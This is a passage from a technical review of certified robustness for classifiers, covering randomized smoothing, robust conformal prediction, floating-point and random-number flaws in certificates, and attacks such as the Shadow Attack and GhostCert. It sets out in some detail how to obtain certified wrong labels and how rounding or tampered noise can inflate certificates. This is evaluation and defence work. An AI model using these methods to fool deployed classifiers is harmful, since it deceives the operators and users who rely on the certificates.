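With ε = 0.05, this radius is 0.187 for CIC, which has 14 features, and 0.25 for HIKARI, which has 25. A certificate has to reach these radii to cover every perturbation the attacker may use, but the comparison used certified accuracy at a radius of only 0.05. Li explains both differences and reports certified accuracy at the larger radii separately.

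With ε = 0.15, the required radii are 0.561 and 0.75. Even a unanimous vote of 200 samples can certify only 0.456 at σ = 0.25, so certified accuracy at those radii is zero. The original and adjusted figures are:

| | CIC, ε = 0.05 | CIC, ε = 0.15 | HIKARI, ε = 0.05 | HIKARI, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported robustness under attack | 91.4% | 91.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Reported certified accuracy, radius ε | 67.5% | 59.4% | 81.7% | 70.0% |
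| Accuracy under attack, all records | about 72% | about 72% | about 87% | about 88% |
| Certified accuracy, radius ε√d | 55.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 0% |

After both adjustments, the gaps at ε = 0.05 are about 17 and 22 points. At ε = 0.15, the certificate gives no guarantee against the full range of allowed perturbations.

Li's study also directly tests the sampling explanation by comparing certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 with 200 and 1,000 samples, taking the 200 from the same noise as the 1,000. With more samples, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.1% on CIC and from 81.7% to 85.8% on HIKARI. This closed less than one point of the reported 24-point gap on CIC and about four points of the 17-point gap on HIKARI.

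The effect is small because a radius of 0.05 requires only 57.9% of the votes. A record passes with about 69% of 200 votes or 63% of 1,000, so the extra samples help only records with a vote share between about 63% and 69%.

The number of samples matters more at radii large enough to cover the attack. With ε = 0.15, certifying any record would take about 550 samples on CIC and 5,100 on HIKARI, even if every vote agreed. Li's explanation is therefore partly right for the fair comparison at ε = 0.15, but it accounts for little of the gap the study reports. Nobody has measured how much 1,000 samples would help at the radii of 0.187 and 0.25, which correspond to ε = 0.05.

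There is also strong evidence that the attack was weak. On HIKARI, the transferred perturbations caused even the unsmoothed classifier to misclassify fewer than 5% of the records it had classified correctly. High robustness after smoothing is therefore unsurprising. Li's earlier work reports success rates above 60% for attacks on the same kind of features, though those attacks may have used larger budgets or targeted models trained without noise.

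An evaluator could attack the smoothed classifier directly, even though converting features to text leaves no convenient gradient. The gradient can be estimated by multiplying each noise sample by the network's output. This method was too noisy for CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, but it is much more practical with 14 features. If a label has half the vote, an estimate from 1,000 samples has a typical error of about 0.33, while the true gradient can be as long as 1.6. Twenty steps would take 20,000 passes through the language model per record, which is feasible for a small part of the test set.

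### Does smoothing protect without a correction?

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski write that smoothed prediction is "inherently more robust", even without a certificate. The coverage results support a modest version of this claim. Uncorrected smoothed sets kept most of their coverage under attacks that defeated ordinary sets, but that coverage fell below 90%. The published attacks may have missed more damaging perturbations, so worst-case coverage could be lower.

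It is less clear how much of the protection comes from smoothing itself. For the smoothed sets, Gendler and colleagues changed the score, but they also used a network trained on noisy images and attacked with SmoothAdv instead of PGD. Two further tests would help separate these effects. One is to build ordinary sets with the noise-trained network and attack them with PGD. The other is to build smoothed sets with the network trained on clean images and attack them with SmoothAdv.

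Another of their experiments suggests that training the network with noise strongly affects coverage under attack. They tested an earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues, which enlarges prediction sets to allow for natural changes in the data but has no guarantee against attacks. On CIFAR-10, its coverage fell below the 90% target with networks trained on clean images or at noise levels of 0.0625 and 0.125, but reached the target with a network trained at 0.25. A method without such a guarantee can therefore pass this attack test if it uses a suitable network.

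Training against the test attack did not remove the need for a correction either. Gendler and colleagues trained a network on SmoothAdv examples with the same radius and noise level as in the test. The uncorrected prediction sets became smaller, and their coverage moved slightly closer to the 90% target with the softmax score but slightly further from it with the adaptive score. Coverage stayed below the target with both scores, and a different attack could lower it more.

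For RCP1, which uses one noisy copy, the half-space bound gives a minimum coverage for any network. Sets built from average scores have no minimum that holds for every network, because if the true labels of nearly all images score just above the threshold, a small drop in scores could remove almost all of those labels from the sets. The calibration scores show whether this is the case, so an operator who uses uncorrected sets should report the lower limit on coverage that those scores imply.

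Gendler and colleagues suggest using uncorrected sets in this way because these sets have the intended 90% coverage on clean images and are smaller than corrected ones. They also propose running a detector on each image and using corrected sets only when it finds an attack. This would reduce the average set size, but the 90% guarantee would no longer hold for attacked images that the detector misses. An attacker who knows the detector can search for perturbations that avoid detection and remove the true label from the prediction set, so the evaluator would have to attack the detector and the prediction sets together.

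## Errors in a guarantee that attack tests can miss

An attack test compares a system's answers with its guarantee but does not check the reasoning behind the guarantee. A system can pass even if that reasoning has a gap, because real networks are usually more robust than the worst case in the proof. The clearest example is RSCP, whose corrected sets kept more than 90% coverage under SmoothAdv even though its proof did not apply to the system that Gendler and colleagues ran.

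### The missing sampling correction in RSCP

The proof behind RSCP's lowered threshold uses the exact average score over all possible noise, but the system averages over only m noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng point out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that smoothing requires estimating the average and then bounding the error of that estimate. RSCP does not bound this error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski describe its guarantee as valid only in the limit of infinitely many noisy copies, and note that the published ImageNet results for CAS had the same limitation.

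A toy case shows that the gap can matter. Suppose the true label scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other. Every image lies on the 0 side, at the distance where exactly 30% of its noisy copies score 1. With r/σ = 0.5, an attacker can reduce this share to 15.3%. If RSCP used exact averages, it would set its threshold at 0.30, lower it to 0.153, and cover every attacked image.

With 256 noisy copies, the calibration scores scatter around 0.30. For a 90% target and a large calibration set, the threshold is about 0.262, which RSCP lowers to 0.128. The true label of an attacked image then needs a score of 1 on at least 33 of the 256 copies. This happens about 88% of the time, so coverage is below the target. Using more copies doesn't help, because every image still lies at the threshold. Coverage settles near 87% for any large finite number.

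The theorem bounds an exact average, but the code computes an estimate. Attack tests can miss this error because scores vary widely across real photographs, so few true labels have scores close enough to the threshold for sampling error to matter. The half-space correction also usually lowers the threshold by more than the attack lowers the scores. Together, these effects leave a margin that hides the error, and a stronger attack on the same photographs might not remove it. An evaluator can find the error by comparing the proof with the code.

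### How RSCP+ repairs the proof

One possible fix is to bound the error of every calibration score. But if each bound holds with probability 0.999 and there are 10,000 calibration images, the chance that all the bounds hold is only about 0.0045%, assuming independent noise. Yan and colleagues propose RSCP+, which avoids this problem by using the estimate itself as the conformity score.

Let s̄ be a label's exact average score and ŝ the average over m noisy copies. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values between 0 and 1, gives the allowance

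b = √(ln(1/β)/(2m)).

The estimate is too high by more than b with probability at most β, and too low by more than b with probability at most β. In the sign convention used here, the RSCP+ theorem states that if x̃ is within r of x, then with probability at least 1 − 2β,

**ŝ(x̃) + b ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x) − b) − r/σ).**

The proof links the two estimates through the exact averages:

1. **From the clean estimate to the clean average.** Except with probability β, s̄(x) ≥ ŝ(x) − b.
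2. **From the clean average to the attacked average.** The half-space bound gives s̄(x̃) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s̄(x)) − r/σ), with no chance of failure.
3. **From the attacked average to the attacked estimate.** Except with probability β, ŝ(x̃) ≥ s̄(x̃) − b. This step requires noise that the attacker could not foresee.

To obtain a coverage guarantee, RSCP+ calibrates at 1 − α + 2β instead of 1 − α. The estimates for the calibration images and the clean test image come from the same procedure, so they are exchangeable. The true label's clean estimate therefore reaches the threshold q with probability at least 1 − α + 2β. Steps 1 and 3 can fail with a total probability of at most 2β, so with probability at least 1 − α, the true label's estimate on the received input is at least

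q⁺ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q − b) − r/σ) − b.

RSCP+ keeps every label whose estimate reaches q⁺. It doesn't have to divide β among the labels, because only the true label can cause a miss. The system never receives the clean test image, so ŝ(x) appears only in the proof.

### What the correction costs

With 256 noisy copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. Suppose q is 0.30 and r/σ is 0.5. Subtracting b from q gives 0.184, the half-space bound lowers this to 0.081, and subtracting b again gives −0.036. Scores are never negative, so every label enters the set. At these settings, RSCP+ can exclude a label only if q is above about 0.36.

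With 10,000 copies, b falls to 0.019 and q⁺ is about 0.122, compared with 0.153 for exact averages. At q = 0.30, RSCP+ needs roughly 400 copies before it can exclude any label.

Yan and colleagues used 256 copies and r/σ = 0.5 in their main experiments. RSCP+ returned every label for every image on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both the softmax and adaptive scores.

One of the two proposed ways to shrink the sets, post-training transformation (PTT), changes the score before smoothing. It ranks each score against the true-label scores of 500 separate images, then applies a steep sigmoid that maps scores in the lowest tenth close to 0 and the rest close to 1. Averaging the result over noisy copies of an image gives roughly the share of copies that score above a threshold, much as in BinCP.

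PTT preserves the order of the raw scores, so it would not change ordinary prediction sets. With smoothing, it reduces the number of scores near the threshold, so lowering the threshold lets in fewer extra labels. PTT makes the sets slightly larger in an artificial case, but this was not observed on real images.

Robust conformal training (RCT) retrains the network's last layer. It splits each training batch into a calibration part and a test part, simulates RSCP on them, and penalises missed labels and large sets. The average set sizes were:

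| Dataset and score | RSCP+ alone | With PTT | With PTT and RCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 10 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 10 | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 100 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive | 100 | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| ImageNet, softmax | 1,000 | 1,000 | not tested |
| ImageNet, adaptive | 1,000 | 94.7 | not tested |

PTT accounts for most of the improvement. RCT helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 with the softmax score, using 4,096 copies instead of 256 reduced the average with PTT from 2.29 to 1.82 labels. Without a sampling correction, PTT gave an average of 1.78 labels, so most of the increase that the correction still causes with PTT comes from using few copies.

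The ImageNet experiments replaced Hoeffding's inequality in step 3 with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which gives a smaller allowance when a label's score varies little between noisy copies. This suits ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 labels score near zero on every copy. The average fell to 59.1 labels with the softmax score and 70.9 with the adaptive score. Step 1 can't use this inequality because the system has no noisy copies of the clean test image to measure the variation from.

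The average set size for softmax was 59.1, with a standard deviation of 136 over 50 random splits. These figures are consistent with one split in which every set contained all 1,000 labels and 49 splits that averaged about 40. If so, an operator with a single calibration set would usually get smaller sets than the average suggests, but would occasionally get useless sets that contain every label.

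### Comparing the theorem, the proof and the code

RSCP's error was a missing step, but a proof can also be about a different quantity than the theorem. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) audits AuditVotes, a published smoothing method. The audit recorded the exact versions of the manuscript, code and trained network, compared the theorem with its proof, and recertified images with the released network.

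The audit found that the theorem and its proof use different probabilities. The proof applies the half-space bound to the joint event that the system keeps a noisy copy and gives it a particular label, but the theorem's radius does not use the probabilities of these joint events.

For example, suppose a system discards half of the noisy copies before voting, and 90% of the remaining copies get label c. Applying the usual formula to 90% gives a radius of 1.28σ. But an attacker can change which copies the system keeps as well as their labels, and only 45% of all copies are kept and labelled c, while 5% are kept and labelled something else. Applying the half-space bound to these two shares guarantees c only up to 0.76σ, and a suitable linear example loses label c just beyond that distance.

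An attack on a real network could easily miss such an error, because the network may well be robust beyond 1.28σ. The audit also checked the code's radius formula, the conservative one that Cohen and colleagues use.

Mistakes in dividing up the failure probability are even harder to detect by attack. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), two earlier papers, one by Voráček and Hein and one by Voráček alone, contain errors of this kind. If such an error raised each certificate's failure probability from 0.001 to 0.002, at most two of 1,000 certificates would be false on average, and an attack would still have to find the perturbations that expose them. An evaluator can instead detect the error by listing every event that could make the certificate false and adding up their probabilities.

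### Rounding at the edge of the certified ball

Proofs of robustness use real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with about seven significant digits in single precision and sixteen in double precision. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched inside certified radii for label changes caused by rounding.

They began with linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. Their attack moves the input by the computed radius straight towards the boundary. It then tries thousands of perturbations that differ only in their last stored digits. An attack succeeds if the label changes and the computed length of the perturbation does not exceed the computed radius.

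On random linear classifiers in higher dimensions, the attack succeeded about half the time, because rounding is about as likely to make the radius too large as too small. Rounding can also make the computed length of the perturbation too short. When the authors replaced the computed length with a guaranteed upper limit, the success rate fell to about 5%. For linear classifiers that distinguish two handwritten digits, the highest success rates were 23.24% with the computed length and 0.16% with the upper limit.

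Guarantees from a neural network verifier also failed. For a small network trained in the usual way, the authors found label-changing perturbations for 9,671 digit images. They then used a verifier based on integer programming to check whether each image was safe at exactly the computed length of its perturbation. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of them, or 15.8%.

PGD misses these errors because its steps are far larger than the rounding errors, and the gradient contains no information about rounding. Most of the errors are too small to matter in practice. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful perturbation had a length of 333.6087764918924.

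Subtracting a small fixed margin from every radius is not a sound solution, because the error depends on the model and the data. The error reached about 1,000 in a linear classifier that the authors built with very large and very small numbers.

Interval arithmetic is sound because it replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result lies between them. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to zero. The authors left the use of interval arithmetic in other verifiers to future work.

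Some certificates have no formula for the radius, so a program must search for it numerically. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) describes a search by repeated halving with an explicit error tolerance. The search returns a radius that is never too large, and a looser tolerance only makes the radius smaller. This controls the error of the search, but rounding within each calculation needs separate treatment.

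Jin and colleagues also reported attacks on randomised smoothing, with success rates of up to 21.11%, but this is weak evidence of a rounding error. At the noise level that gave the 21.11% rate, using 10,000 noise samples instead of 100 reduced it to 4.79%. More samples would make unlucky votes rarer but would not reduce rounding of the inputs. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce the result and suspected that the attack had mistaken unlucky votes for real label changes.

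### Rounding that defeats smoothing

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, found a much larger error using a one-line base classifier. It takes a number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns label 1 if the result equals x exactly. With real numbers the label would always be 1, but on a computer it depends on rounding.

In the experiment, the classifier labeled 100,000 copies with added noise of σ = 0.5. Starting from 210/255, all the copies got label 1. Starting from 0, only 46% did, so the smoothed label there is 0. The certificate at 210/255 had a radius of 1.26 with a simple sampling bound, and would have had a radius of 1.9 with the usual Clopper–Pearson bound. Both radii include the point 0, which is only 0.82 away and has a different smoothed label.

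The half-space bound relies on the noisy copies of two nearby inputs having similar distributions. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, it rounds the sum, and the possible results depend on the original value. A classifier can use the last digits of the result to identify which input the noise was added to.

The effect grows quickly with the number of pixels. Voráček and Hein considered two CIFAR-10 images that differ by at most two brightness levels per pixel value, with σ = 1. For each changed value, the chance that the noisy value from the first image could also have come from the second is at most 99%. With 1,536 changed values, the chance that the whole noisy image could also have come from the second is about two in ten million. In exact arithmetic, however, the two noise distributions would overlap by at least 88%.

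They used this effect to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with the ten classes grouped into two. Standard smoothing certified every image at a radius of 3, but each had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to get excellent certificates on a test set it knew in advance.

A gradient attack is likely to miss this because the exact comparison gives no useful gradient. A normally trained network may also have nothing for the attack to find. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Voráček and Hein tested, certified accuracy with sound and standard smoothing differed by at most one percentage point. This suggests that published figures for similar networks are about right, but it doesn't prove that the individual certificates are valid.

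The one-line classifier is a good test of certification code. An evaluator can run the code on it at 210/255 and measure the vote at 0. If the certified radius exceeds 0.82 but the vote at 0 clearly goes to the other label, the procedure is unsound.

The sound procedure rounds noisy pixel values to whole brightness levels, which removes the telltale digits. The half-space bound still applies because the rounding counts as part of the base classifier. Rounding ordinary computer-generated noise would leave small errors from the noise generator, so the procedure chooses each rounded noise value directly. It draws a random 64-bit integer and looks it up in a table of cut-offs calculated to high precision. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the chance of even one wrong value is below four in a million.

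With this procedure, the certified radius of the one-line classifier drops to 0.6, which is consistent with the different label at 0.82. The time to certify a CIFAR-10 image rose from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 with the same noise for all images, and to 31.7 with new noise for each image. Each certificate remains valid if the noise is reused, but the failures are no longer independent, so an evaluator who finds several false certificates can't use the earlier calculation for independent failures to judge whether they are due to chance.

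### Faulty random numbers

The sound procedure still assumes that the computer's random numbers behave like fair coin tosses. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson examined what happens when someone tampers with these numbers. They altered the generator so that the noise distribution was flatter or more peaked than a Gaussian, or lopsided. They then certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noise samples each.

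In the most damaging version, which used lopsided noise, one image's radius became 81 times larger. Among the images that got the same label with altered and unaltered noise, the altered noise made the radius more than 1.5 times as large for 28% and smaller for 24%. The classifier's accuracy changed too little to raise suspicion. The experiment compared altered radii with unaltered ones and did not search for adversarial examples, so it shows that the larger certificates were unjustified but not how many were false.

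An attack test can miss an inflated radius because correctly computed radii are often conservative, so the inflated one may still happen to hold. If the evaluator uses the same faulty noise generator, the test also measures the classifier under the wrong noise.

Such an error can happen without tampering. A programmer might pass the variance, 0.25, to a function that expects the standard deviation, 0.5. The noise is then half as strong as intended, but the code still uses σ = 0.5 in the formula, so every radius is twice as large as it should be. Measuring the standard deviation of the noise would reveal this immediately.

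Subtler changes are harder to detect. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes 15 tests for random bits, intended mainly for cryptography. Three of them reliably detected all the altered generators when given a million bits. But they needed more than 100,000 bits to reliably detect the two subtlest versions, and the recommended minimum for these three tests is 100 bits.

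Testing the Gaussian noise itself is more direct. With 5,000 values, the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard test of whether numbers follow a normal distribution, detected all but one of the lopsided and peaked versions. The one it missed had a p-value of 0.045, above the rejection threshold of 0.01. No normality test the authors tried detected every version reliably, and one rejected an honest generator.

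They therefore recommend checking about 100,000 values with several tests designed for Gaussian noise, and including such tests in official standards. They also recommend reviewing the generator's design and code, because even these tests can miss problems. For critical systems, the review should cover the code that turns random bits into Gaussian noise. The full NIST tests take hours, so an operator would need separate, faster tests to monitor a running system.

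Voráček and Hein suggest cryptographically secure generators, whose output no efficient test can distinguish from true randomness. Dahiya and colleagues point out that this protects only the random bits, since an attacker could still alter the step that turns them into Gaussian noise. Using secure bits with a precisely calculated table of cut-offs would address both the bits and their conversion into noise.

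The noise samples must be independent as well as have the right distribution. Suppose a program processes 100,000 noisy copies in 100 batches but restarts the generator with the same seed for each batch. It then counts the same 1,000 votes 100 times. If those votes are unanimous, the program reports a radius of 3.8σ, although 1,000 votes justify only 2.5σ. One batch would pass a normality test, so the evaluator should also check for repeated noise across batches.

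The base classifier must also classify each noisy copy independently of the others. Voráček and Hein give the extreme example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and another label afterwards. A more likely mistake is to leave a network in training mode. Batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling a network's internal values, then makes each output depend on the other images in the batch. An evaluator can check for this by running the same noisy copies in a different order and with different batch sizes. A deterministic network should give each copy the same output every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

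## Attacks that go beyond the certified radius

A certificate can mislead the person who relies on it even when the proof, the code and the random numbers are all correct. The certified label can be stable but wrong, and the certificate doesn't show whether somebody altered the input before it arrived. Certified accuracy excludes certificates for wrong labels, but a deployed system can't exclude them because it has neither the clean image nor its true label.

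Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, always with 75% of the vote. At σ = 0.5, every input gets a certified radius of 0.34, whatever the picture shows. They would describe the radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. That input may be an attacked image or a correctly classified one.

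### The distance between two certified labels

Suppose a clean image x has a certificate for "cat" at radius R, and an altered image x̃ has one for "dog" at radius R′. Let D be the distance between them, and suppose D is less than R + R′. Take the point z on the straight line between the images, a fraction R/(R + R′) of the way from x to x̃. Its distances from the two images are

‖z − x‖ = D·R/(R + R′) < R and ‖z − x̃‖ = D·R′/(R + R′) < R′.

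The smoothed classifier would have to label z both "cat" and "dog", which is impossible. Therefore

**D ≥ R + R′.**

To get a certificate of radius R′ for a wrong label, an attacker has to move the image a distance of at least R + R′, where R is the clean image's certified radius. Against a linear classifier with exact vote shares, that distance is also enough, because moving straight towards the boundary reaches it after a distance R, and each further unit of distance adds one unit to R′. The argument works for any norm, provided both certificates use the same one.

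An evaluator can use this to detect false certificates with little compute. If two images with different certified labels are closer than R + R′, at least one of the certificates is false. With smoothing, repeating both certificates with new noise helps show whether the conflict came from an unlucky noise sample or an error, as with any apparent break.

Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error of this kind in a certifier that Leino and colleagues wrote for Lipschitz-bounded networks. If the network gave all labels the same score for an input, the program certified that input at any radius. The true radius is zero, because such an input lies on the boundary between all the labels. Tobler et al. used gradient descent to find inputs with all scores equal to zero for all three image datasets they tried. A certified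 ball of unlimited radius overlaps every other one, so the distance test would expose this bug immediately. Ordinary attacks would probably miss the bug, because they raise a wrong label's score instead of searching for a tie.

The inequality also suggests using the certified radius to decide when to refuse an input. Suppose a system accepts a label only if the radius is at least 0.5. Apart from sampling failures, any two inputs that it accepts with different labels are at least 1.0 apart. So if it accepts a clean image with the correct label, an attacker has to move the image by at least 1.0 to get a wrong label accepted. However, the system refuses more clean images, and an attacker who only wants refusals has an easier task.

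### The Shadow Attack

Nothing in the inequality prevents an attacker from simply going further. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, did this with their Shadow Attack, which drops the limit on the perturbation's length and penalises changes that a person would notice. For a wrong label b, it searches for the δ that minimises

E[−log F_b(x + δ + ε)] + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·TV(δ) + λ₃·S(δ),

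where F_b is the softmax probability of b, ε is the smoothing noise, and the λs are fixed weights. C grows when the perturbation changes a colour channel strongly overall, TV when neighbouring pixels change by different amounts, and S when the red, green and blue values change differently. The resulting perturbation is a smooth, nearly grey shading. Its ℓ2 length can be very large because it covers the whole image.

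The first term averages the losses over noisy copies. This average is a poor objective for overturning a vote, but it suits this purpose because a large radius requires a nearly unanimous vote, and the average gives most weight to the copies that the classifier does not yet label b. Raising the share of b from 90% to 99% increases the radius from 1.28σ to 2.33σ.

Ghiasi and colleagues used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps per image. They tried every wrong label on CIFAR-10 and ten labels on ImageNet. The attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier did not abstain, and a version limited to purely grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. The average certified radii were:

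| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The paper describes the attacked images' radii as larger on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at σ = 0.25, where the difference is small. The ImageNet result may be weaker because the attack tried so few target labels. On CIFAR-10, someone who took a large radius as a sign that an image was unaltered would trust the attacked images more than the natural ones.

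The problem also affects certification methods that don't use smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 networks certified with CROWN-IBP, which works layer by layer to bound the network's output and needs no noise. On nine small networks with an ℓ∞ limit of 2 brightness levels, an average of 46% of attacked images were certified with a wrong label, while only 42% of natural images were certified with the right one.

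### GhostCert

Shadow Attack perturbations are long, which leaves open whether certificates for wrong labels require such large changes. Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, tried to get them with shorter ones. Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier:

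1. **Regions.** A segmentation model divides the image along the outlines of objects.
2. **Selection.** The attack compares each region with a map of the pixels that most influence the classifier's decision, and keeps the five regions that overlap best.
3. **Perturbation.** PGD maximises the average loss over noisy copies, changing only pixels in those regions and keeping the ℓ2 length within a budget of 2 to 10. To obtain a particular wrong label, it minimises the loss for that label instead.

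Vo and colleagues tested three defences on ImageNet: a smoothed ResNet-50, a smoothed ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks, and DensePure, which removes noise with a diffusion model before a vision transformer classifies the image. They used 100 correctly classified images for each model and noise level.

GhostCert succeeded in nearly 100% of attacks against the ensemble at σ = 0.25, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a chosen label, GhostCert's success rate was over 80% and the Shadow Attack's was just over 20%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert's rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the budget, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

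Two of their examples show the sizes involved:

| | Clean radius | Wrong label's radius | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, Shadow Attack | 0.40 | 1.14 | 13.28 |
| First image, GhostCert | 0.40 | 1.23 | 4 |
| Second image, Shadow Attack | 0.58 | 1.23 | 12.94 |
| Second image, GhostCert | 0.58 | 1.23 | 6 |

All four pairs satisfy the inequality easily. For GhostCert on the first image, the two radii add up to 1.63, less than half the distance of 4. The radius 1.23 repeats because Vo and colleagues certified with 1,000 noise samples, and 1.23 is the largest radius that 1,000 unanimous votes can give at σ = 0.5. If the examples use that noise level, the wrong label won every vote, and more samples would have given it a larger radius.

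Across all the tests, the single network's radii for wrong labels often matched or exceeded its clean radii. For the ensemble at σ = 1, the radii for wrong labels stayed below the clean radii with every attack.

The untargeted success rates probably overstate how often users would see a certified wrong answer. An appendix defines success as any result other than a certificate for the original label, which would include abstentions. In targeted attacks on the single network at σ = 0.5 with a budget of 2, GhostCert made the system abstain on 84% of images. The targeted success rate is more informative because it requires a certificate for the chosen label. In a test on only 20 images against the ensemble at σ = 0.5, the targeted rate was 0% with a budget of 2 and 30% with a budget of 10.

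The same small test casts some doubt on whether the regions matter. In untargeted attacks, perturbing a random half of the pixels worked about as well as perturbing the selected regions. In targeted attacks with a budget of 10, perturbing the selected regions succeeded on 30% of images and perturbing random pixels on 5%, but that is a difference of only five images.

### Certificates that guide the attacker

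An attacker can also use certificates to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The attack in *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) computes a certificate at every step of this search.

While the current point still has the original label, the attack takes steps slightly longer than the certified radius. If the radius is 0.3, for example, no adversarial example lies within 0.3 of that point, so a shorter step would be wasted. Once the attack reaches a wrong label, it uses the certificate for that label to move back towards the clean image. If the new radius is 0.2, it can move back almost 0.2 and keep the wrong label. Repeating this shortens the perturbation. The final image still has a certificate for the wrong label, but usually a small one, because each move back brings the image closer to the decision boundary.

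The comparison with PGD, also run against the smoothed classifier, gave:

| Dataset | σ | Success, guided | Success, PGD | Median length, guided | Median length, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

On CIFAR-10, the guided attack shortened the median perturbation by 10% to 14% with almost the same success rate and took less than half the time. For 87% of the images at σ = 0.5, it found the shortest perturbation of all the attacks tested.

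The larger reductions on ImageNet are harder to interpret. Each median covers only the images on which that attack succeeded, so the guided attack may have a shorter median partly because it failed on the difficult images. Cullen and colleagues also tuned PGD on only 50 ImageNet images instead of the usual 500 because it took so long to run.

These attacks also put an upper bound on how loose the certificates are. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the median successful perturbation was only 56% longer than the certified radius.

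### Should users see the radius?

Cullen and colleagues conclude from their attack that operators should keep certificates confidential. Hiding only the radius isn't enough, because anyone who has the vote shares and σ can calculate it. Even an estimate of σ 50% too high helped the attack in some settings. They recommend releasing only the label, and in their 2025 paper they argue that only people with trusted access to the model should see certificates.

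The experiments give limited support for this advice. The attacker in them could compute gradients of the smoothed classifier, and anyone with that much access can also compute the certificates, so withholding the radius would make no difference. Withholding it could hinder an attacker who can only submit images and read the answers, but Cullen and colleagues did not measure by how much, and they note that this attacker could train a substitute model.

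Keeping the radius secret also hurts honest users, who can't tell whether the guarantee covers the perturbations they are worried about, and it prevents outside auditors from running the distance test. An operator could compromise by publishing certified accuracy for the whole test set and telling each user only whether an answer meets a fixed radius. That reveals less than the exact radius, but an attacker could still use it to find out when a wrong label's certified radius is large enough to pass.

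### What the certificate promised

Defenders of certification can reply that none of these attacks breaks a guarantee. An ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.40 does not cover a perturbation of length 4. Ghiasi et al., Vo et al. and Cullen et al. all acknowledge that the certificates remain valid, although their papers' titles refer to breaking certified defences.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends these guarantees as a minimal requirement for using models where security matters, and as a way out of the cycle in which each new attack defeats the latest defence. Real attackers may not be limited to an ℓ2 ball, but they can also make small changes, so a classifier that fails against small changes will fail against real attackers.

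Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they worry that the word "guarantee" encourages operators to neglect other safeguards. They offer no study of certificate users to support this claim about behavior. They also go too far in suggesting that only the absence of a certificate provides reliable information. If an attacker can move an image by less than r, and the received image has a certified radius of at least r, then the clean image has the same label, so the user knows that any attack did not change the label. However, a user can rarely be sure that the attacker kept to the limit.

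### What an evaluator should add

Most published curves show certified accuracy and accuracy under attack up to the same radius. An evaluator should continue the attack to several times the certified radius and run the full certification procedure on each attacked image. It helps to choose in advance the radius that a user would find reassuring.

The rate of certified wrong answers is the share of attacked images that get a wrong label with a certificate at that radius. As with the false-approval rate that Zargarbashi and colleagues use for proxy certificates, the evaluator should report it with a second figure, the share of certified answers that are wrong. The evaluator should report both figures for clean images too, since some natural mistakes get certificates.

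*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) measures certified accuracy before and after a PGD attack on the input. But a drop could mean either that the system rejects attacked images or that it certifies wrong labels for them, which is much worse for the user.

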